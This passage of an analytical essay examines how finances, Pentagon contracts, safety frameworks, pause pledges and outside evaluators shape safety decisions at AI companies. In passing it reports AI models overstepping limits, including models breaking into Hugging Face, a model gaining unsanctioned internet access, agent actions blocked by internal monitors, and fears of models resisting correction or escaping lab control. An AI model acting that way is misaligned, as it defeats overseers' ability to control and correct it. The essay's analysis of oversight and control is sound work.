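Like Google, Meta and Microsoft could afford to shelve a dangerous model. Advertising revenue supported Meta through its bad year in 2025, and Microsoft relied on OpenAI for years.

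Meta's advertising income would let it sit out the AI race, but Griffin reports that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure. Zuckerberg thinks that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and warns that a policy delaying American releases by a month could endanger the country's lead. His August essay runs to more than 6,500 words without mentioning advertising, as PPC Land noticed, though advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter. That income lets Meta stay in a race that a poorer company would have to leave.

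An established business has good reason to prevent harms that would drive away its users or advertisers. It has much less financial reason to prevent the worst harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, a company worth $2 trillion bears at most a fiftieth of it, and a small chance of that loss is easy to overlook beside next quarter's sales. The same is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, but their founders started them partly because they feared such a disaster, so someone there is more likely to bring it up.

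Suleyman talks about loss of control as openly as people at Anthropic do, which is evidence that an established company can also employ someone with these concerns. Microsoft could afford to act on his warnings, but like Demis Hassabis at Google, he depends on the chief executive above him.

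## Whether commercial pressure decides how much safety a company buys

Safety work takes researchers, chips and time that a company could use to make its models more capable. People disagree about whether the need to earn money leads companies to do more of this work or less.

The hopeful view is that profits pay for safety and customers reward it. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company also has a selfish reason to be careful. It warns investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

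The opposing view is that investors and rivals punish delay. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot than Anthropic's. Analysts might then call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it had made the right decision. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

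Anthropic's documents contain evidence for both sides. The prospectus also says that returns on safety spending are unclear, and that revenue depends on releasing new models in a "continuous and overlapping cadence". In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that building AI safely isn't "a niche concern or a competitive differentiator". She probably meant that every company should do it, but if safety doesn't set Anthropic apart, customers have little reason to pay Anthropic more for it.

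### Who can afford to wait

Google is still the richest company building frontier models. Alphabet took in $127.6 billion between July and September 2026, including $82.0 billion from advertising and $30.7 billion from its cloud business, which doubled in a year, according to Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026).

Alphabet's patience costs far more than it used to, though. Its capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter, ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports, and for the second quarter in a row it spent more cash than its businesses brought in. Its shares fell almost 9% in late trading. It plans to invest $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. The 2026 amount equals about seven months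 of its advertising revenue. Fortune puts this year's plans at about $220 billion for Amazon, $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together still hold enough votes to stop other investors from replacing Alphabet's board, but a company investing this much needs products that earn the money back.

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the same quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its customers are mainly businesses, and more than 11,900 of them had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. But large customers can leave. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of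 AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, while cutting prices to win business customers from Anthropic. The revenue gap between the two companies is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

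OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from businesses too, according to its president, Greg Brockman. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). In August the company said advertising revenue was on track to reach $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of the $50 billion annual revenue pace it reported to investors in September, so advertisers can't yet have much influence over it. Investors have more, because OpenAI has to keep persuading them to cover its losses.

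The table sets these results beside the overall safety grades that the Future of Life Institute gave in July.

| Company | Main source of money | Latest result | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Advertising, then cloud | $26.2 billion net profit in the third quarter | C |
| Meta | Advertising, $59.4 billion in one quarter | Profitable | D+ |
| Anthropic | Sales to businesses | $0.6 billion operating loss in the third quarter | C+ |
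| OpenAI | Businesses and subscribers | $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter | C |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Satellite internet | $6.4 billion loss on AI in 2025 | F |

Meta is more profitable than OpenAI but gets a lower safety grade, which suggests that higher profits don't lead a company to do more about safety. But five companies are too few to prove much, and the grades partly reflect how much each company discloses. Fear of the technology doesn't predict the grades either. Elon Musk has warned about extinction for longer than almost anyone else who runs an AI company, yet xAI's grade is low.

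A company's ability to wait also depends on what it has already promised to pay. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It could still cover that amount about three times over, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and its November share sale raised more than $100 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

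After the first year, the bill rises to an average of about $116 billion a year, as Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030. Its sales would have to rise by about 70% just to match that, before it paid any salaries. A three-month delay would therefore do little damage, but a two-year pause could ruin the company. Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but the contracts he signed will make a long slowdown harder for him to accept.

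### Rivals who own and supply one another

Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic, and each owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). When Anthropic listed its shares, Alphabet, Microsoft and four chip companies took part in a further private sale worth $26 billion. Microsoft also owns 27% of OpenAI.

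Much of the money goes back to the investors. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage", thezvi notes. Its deal with SpaceX has also grown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which it expects in December. That is $37 billion a year, nearly six times what SpaceX lost on AI in 2025. One of Musk's competitors is now helping to pay for xAI, though the payments aren't all profit because SpaceX has to pay for the chips and electricity.

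These ties give the investors less formal power than the size of the deals suggests. Google and Amazon get Anthropic shares without votes, so they can't use those shares to remove a director who delays a model. Their power as suppliers is more worrying. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the big cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to compute. A company in that position may hesitate to criticize a supplier's safety record, although no public evidence shows a supplier using its contracts to change an Anthropic safety decision.

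In theory, Google's ties to Anthropic could make Google more careful. If a customer moves from Gemini to Claude while Google is fixing a flaw, Google gets part of the money back through its stake in Anthropic and the compute that Anthropic rents from it. Google therefore loses less by being second than a company with no such stake would. But Brin wants Google to win, and the company has hurried to catch up, which suggests that its leaders care about more than the group's total income.

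The same stake gives Google a reason to dislike delays at Anthropic. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google more than $10 billion on paper. Alphabet's share portfolio lost $8.7 billion in the third quarter. CNBC linked the loss to SpaceX and Anthropic, while TheWrap linked it to SpaceX alone. Over the first nine months of the year, Alphabet's profit more than doubled while its sales grew by less than a quarter, so earlier gains on such stakes probably explain much of its profit. An industry-wide slowdown would hurt Google as a developer, a supplier of computing power and a shareholder.

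### What companies spend on safety

Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

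The 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the computers that answer customers' questions. If research took half of all Anthropic's compute, safety research would account for about 3% of the total. The figure also covers only one week, which may be unrepresentative, particularly if a large training run was under way. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these, which would make it harder for the company to skew them in its favor.

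In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had already secured. This was less generous than it sounds, because it excluded any compute acquired later. If OpenAI acquired ten times as much over the next four years, the promised share would be about 2% of the total. The team reportedly never received even that.

No comparable figure exists for Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or SpaceX, or for OpenAI today. Staff numbers are also hard to compare, because companies don't agree on which jobs count as safety work. Google's responsible AI team had about 90 people when the company moved it out of DeepMind, but that team did only part of Google's safety work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

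Anthropic also has not disclosed how much money it spends on safety. Its prospectus calls the work "resource-intensive" and says the company must divide limited funds between safety, compute and expensive researchers. Money can't be the tightest limit, because Anthropic still had most of the $141 billion it had raised by June. Chips and experienced researchers are scarcer, and Anthropic chooses how to divide them.

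Companies would do some safety work under almost any commercial pressure. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and the company screens every action they take. Its monitors blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. An agent that deletes a database or leaks a password hurts Anthropic first, so the company would pay for this screening even if it cared only about its own business. The company has less to gain commercially from finding out whether a model two generations from now will resist correction.

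Devoting a constant share of compute to safety may also achieve less over time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times. If models improve twice as fast and the people checking them don't speed up, each model gets half as much study. AI can speed up safety research too, but some checks, such as watching how customers use a model over several months, still take as long as before.

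### The Pentagon's terms

A company can lose business by keeping a principle that a customer wants it to drop. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers would be the first to decide what was lawful, and American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A company that agreed to those terms kept little right to object to how the Pentagon used its models.

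Anthropic already sold to the military, but it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract. In late February the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a term normally used for suppliers whose products might compromise military systems. The label can cost a supplier more than losing the contract, because other companies that work for the Pentagon may also have to avoid it.

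Google signed a contract on those terms in April. OpenAI also has a Pentagon contract. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses and then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, while xAI also sought defence work.

Google's choice is hard to explain by the contract's revenue. Its cloud business takes in about $10 billion a month, so a contract worth $1 billion a year would add less than 1%. Google's leaders may have believed their own argument, made when the company dropped its weapons pledge, that AI companies should help democracies with national security. They had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. The government regulates Google as well as buying from it, so the company could have lost far more than one contract by refusing.

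Employees pushed the other way and failed. Alex Turner resigned over the contract, but losing one safety researcher does little harm to a company of Google's size. The union campaign could do more harm if enough of Gemini's engineers refused to work.

Anthropic's refusal was costly, but less so than it first appears. Its revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, right after the Pentagon's label. A contract worth $1 billion a year would have made up about 1.5% of its sales at the third-quarter rate. The clash may also have won it some customers and made it more attractive to the researchers it wants to hire.

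Amodei has cited the episode as proof that Anthropic makes sacrifices for its principles. Replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, he listed it alongside support for export controls, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, aggressive filtering of biological questions and the delay of the Mythos model. He conceded that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Calvin's own list includes a custom chip team, $500 billion of compute deals and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

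Conviction explains Anthropic's refusal better than concern for reputation does. Nobody could know beforehand that sales would boom, so a company that cared only about reputation would probably have looked for a vague compromise before the Pentagon acted. But the conviction covers only two uses of AI, and the war that began days later showed how much military use it still permits.

### The strike on Minab

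The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

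Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. If so, the military relied on Anthropic's model in a war within days of calling the company a supply-chain risk. Replacing a model takes time, but the overlap makes the label look more like a punishment than a finding about Claude.

Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He added that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", citing the reported link to Minab.

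His answer may be accurate but still troubling. A person who approves a target every minute or two is formally in control, but may have no time to notice that a building on the list has become a school. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though different officers presumably shared the work. The limits that Anthropic gave up a contract to defend would not have prevented a strike of this kind, and the company couldn't see how its model was being used. Better safeguards would have had to include a record of the model's recommendations and a right to inspect it afterwards, and the Pentagon would have had to accept both.

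Maven also grew out of the project that Google's employees protested in 2018. Google declined to renew its contract, and the military found other suppliers. When several companies can do the job, one company's restraint mostly affects which of them gets paid. Refusal can still matter, because a supplier with strict terms can change how a system works, and one that is hard to replace can bargain.

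### Models held back from sale

Mythos, which Anthropic delayed and then restricted to selected users, is the best-known case of a company keeping a valuable model from most of its customers. It found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, for as little as $50 a run. In June, Anthropic sold the public a version with more safeguards, Fable 5. Within days the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, and OpenAI's Sol later faced similar restrictions.

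The safety explanation for the delay is strong. Software companies need weeks or months to fix thousands of flaws, and anyone with $50 could have exploited one in the meantime. Anthropic also had a reputation to protect, since a wave of attacks on hospitals using its newest model would have been a disaster for a company whose business depends on trust. Announcing a model that is too powerful to sell is also good advertising.

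Cost may also have played a part. Anthropic has been so short of compute that it took on an extra $5 billion of it under short-term contracts in the third quarter. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by restricting its most demanding model, because it can use the same chips to sell another one. Anthropic's restraint was real, but the company could sell nearly everything it could run at the time, and its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second while most customers had no access to Mythos.

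OpenAI made a comparable choice while in worse financial shape. In late September it held back a new model after poor results in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times. Earlier in the year it had paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Pausing training sets a company back further, because it also delays every later model. After the break-in, though, OpenAI also had lawsuits and regulators to consider.

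OpenAI's postponed stock market listing is harder to interpret. Sam Altman has linked the delay to growing safety risks, but the company loses more than it earns and would have had trouble selling its shares alongside Anthropic's. He may have had both reasons, though safety sounds better in public.

On November 24th, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Most of these accounts are anonymous, and employees who fear a model may know less about its safeguards than the people who designed them. But they have little financial reason to voice these fears, since many own shares that would lose value if training stopped.

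A company that keeps a model internal gives up much less if the model's most valuable use is building the next one than if it is a chatbot. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled includes models that the public couldn't use, and thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI. A company following that plan can withhold a model from its customers, appear cautious and still get much of what it wanted from the model. The public would be safer from misuse, but the model could still escape human control from inside the laboratory. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

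## What the safety promises commit each company to

Companies decide in private whether to withhold a model, but most of the large developers have published a safety framework that describes how they will decide. Twelve had done so by late 2025, keeping a promise they made around a summit in Seoul the year before. A typical framework works like this:

1. The company names a danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.
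2. It sets a threshold for how much help is too much.
3. It tests its models to see whether they are near the threshold.
4. It requires safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold, such as filters on answers and better protection against theft of the weights.
5. It promises to stop training or releasing the model if those safeguards aren't ready.

Unless a safety promise requires a company to pause, the company can find that its model is dangerous and carry on anyway. The threshold for pausing matters just as much, because the company doesn't have to pause until it declares that the threshold has been crossed.

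### One threshold in five frameworks

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a biology graduate through making and spreading a known pathogen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) would rate this capability "High", because the model gives meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training. OpenAI would need safeguards before releasing the model. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or create one without human help. OpenAI also requires safeguards while such a model is being developed.

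Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar lower threshold, which covers significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as today's, including classifiers that block dangerous answers and rewards for people who find ways around them. The higher threshold covers a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. For that level, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans only to extend its current protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

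Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google checks whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". If it does, the "appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't identify, must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model. In April, Google added a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe.

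*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks. In its framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and clearly promised to stop development if its safeguards failed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Meta's revised framework for its account of how disasters might happen, but found it inadequate on chemical and biological risks and complained that Meta doesn't disclose its thresholds.

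xAI was the most concrete about the danger. It set its limit at an attack that kills more than 100 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and it listed five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. It was much vaguer about its response, saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". An earlier draft had contained specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, Stelling and colleagues report.

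The frameworks also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with having no generative AI. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of making a weapon unaided, a 4% chance with models anyone can already use, and a 5% chance with the new model. The new model adds four percentage points over having no AI but only one over what is already available, so a company using Meta's 2025 wording could argue that its model doesn't "uniquely" enable anything.

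At a later stage, when Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether rivals' publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

Most of these protections apply at release. Google says its safeguards against misuse are required "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development", although its rules on models that speed up AI research also cover high-risk use inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. A company can therefore follow its framework fully while its employees use a model that nobody outside has checked.

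In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified Astra as Critical. A firm classification would have required a broader pause, because OpenAI promises in its framework to "halt further development" at that level until it has set out adequate safeguards.

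So the framework did change what OpenAI did. But OpenAI also announced that month that it was rewriting the framework, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The company said it was adopting tougher safeguards than before, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That may be true, and thresholds written before anyone had seen such models may well need revising. But this is a poor time for a company to rewrite its own limits, because it now knows exactly which ones would restrict it.

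### Two outside assessments

Stelling, Murray and their colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that examines how companies manage AI risk. They scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores.

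Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between that combined best and the median was widest for governance (75% against 20%), which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies could close much of that gap without a scientific breakthrough, since other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades.

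Controlling a model that resists its developers is harder, and the median score for measures against this was 6%. None of the companies stated what probability of disaster it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not specify in its text whether it would release a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing such harm, or one in a hundred.

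The Future of Life Institute looks at companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers how well prepared a company is for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Institute's overall grade, 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Grade for existential safety |
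|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | F |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | D |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | F | D | F |
| Alibaba | No framework | D- | D- | F |

No company scored above D+ on existential safety. (The index's text gives the highest score as C- and OpenAI's overall grade as C+, but its tables show lower grades for both.) The reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" for such systems, and graded them above the rest mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

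Of the five companies in both assessments, Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest and xAI lowest in each. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would provide, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks. The assessments disagree about Google and Meta. SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks, and Google lost points because its framework relied more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". The institute also gave Google credit for its research and testing.

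SaferAI's scores also don't measure whether a company kept a promise or whether the promise was any good, only whether the company made it. Stelling and her colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share its test results. They also scored Anthropic's policy before the company dropped its main pledge to pause, so Anthropic's 34% score is out of date.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and at least one of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur of Encode, runs an advocacy group. A panel with more people who think the danger is exaggerated would probably have given higher grades for existential safety. The reviewers also set their own weights within each area, and the institute couldn't verify what companies told it. I would trust the companies' ranking more than their grades, especially where the gap is large, as between Anthropic and xAI.

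### How the pause promises changed

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise didn't depend on what anyone else did. By May 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the general pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

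Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. It will delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies when a rival with weak safety measures is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be most tempted to relax its own. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

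Both promises also depend on what counts as "highly capable". Anthropic's definition requires either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons probably connected with automated research. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which is close to that second threshold, but the estimate has a wide range and Anthropic decides whether it has reached the threshold.

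Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument is reasonable for a pause lasting years but less convincing for a delay of a few weeks to finish a safeguard. In the policy, Anthropic also admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

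Critics say people had relied on the old promise. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer rely on any laboratory's promises. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls that Anthropic employees never described the pledge as depending on competitors. Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document. But a company that reserves the right to change a promise should expect outsiders to trust that promise less, especially if the company changes it when keeping it is about to become burdensome.

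Other companies changed their wording in similar ways. OpenAI's 2023 framework barred the release of any model that still posed a high risk after safeguards, and barred further development of any that still posed a critical one. The 2025 version kept a halt at the Critical level but added that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", as Fortune (2025) reported. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

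Google's first framework said that if safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model below the threshold. The institute's reviewers think Google has effectively voided this commitment. The 2026 version relies on Google's judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, "balancing safety with innovation". Google's stated reason is that some safeguards do society little good unless every company with a similar model adopts them. Google published this version without a press release, unlike all the earlier ones, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

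Google's reasoning is fairly sound for misuse, since a criminal whom Gemini refuses can go to a model with weaker filters. It doesn't work for loss of control, because Google's model could do just as much damage by escaping even if a rival's model escaped too. The framework partly reflects this, since it doesn't list competitors' safeguards among the factors for deciding how closely to monitor models that could undermine human control.

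Clauses like these can weaken safeguards across the industry without any company breaking a promise. Suppose three companies block 99%, 95% and 60% of dangerous requests. If each may adjust to match the weakest, all three can end up at about 60%. OpenAI would still meet its condition of staying more protective at 61%, although its promise not to increase the overall risk should stop it from going that low.

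Companies have nevertheless paused more in 2026 than their weaker promises would suggest. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got limited internet access on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

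Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause nine months earlier, and Google and OpenAI were close behind it, so the pause is good evidence that its concern is sincere. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls such steps voluntary and says only that Anthropic hopes to formalize them over time. Until it does, the company can resume releases whenever it chooses.

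### What the law now adds

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

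California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This makes published promises harder to ignore, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that writes that it "may" pause can't easily violate that sentence, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fine is also small, given that Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

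The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties, with fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Alphabet. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, so they have less freedom to choose their own standard than in California. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

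These rules cover only part of what happens inside an AI lab. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework applies mainly to models the company has released, but it also covers internal models in some cases, when they might get around human oversight.

Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). SpaceX could have to change the most, because xAI apparently has no safety team. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors will start without knowing exactly what to check against.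 The accord creates no legal penalty for missing the deadline, but a company that did would face embarrassment and perhaps an angry administration.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders can't tell from a law or a document-based assessment whether a company does what it says. In September, Amodei proposed giving them employee-like access so that they could check this "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

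Anthropic has since given this access to six people from METR, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI chose four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Anthropic's arrangement seems stronger on paper because the access is broader and the company has less control over publication. OpenAI's has the advantage that four groups are less likely than one to miss a problem.

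METR is a natural choice, since it first proposed the kind of policy these frameworks are based on. That could also make it slower to conclude that the whole approach doesn't work. Because METR now examines both companies, a mistake in its methods could affect its judgement of each.

In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific and the result is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the test, ran it and graded it. An evaluator from METR with access to the underlying data could check whether the comparison was fair.

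Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where government examiners work inside large banks. Those examiners report to regulators who can fine a bank or force it to change how it operates. METR can publish what it finds, but it can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

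## Whether another careful competitor makes the race safer

Evaluators can't force a company to slow down, so its caution still depends partly on how close its competitors are. Larry Page wanted to build advanced AI inside Google, where many of the best researchers already worked. Elon Musk, OpenAI's founders and Anthropic's founders each started a new company in response to one they distrusted.

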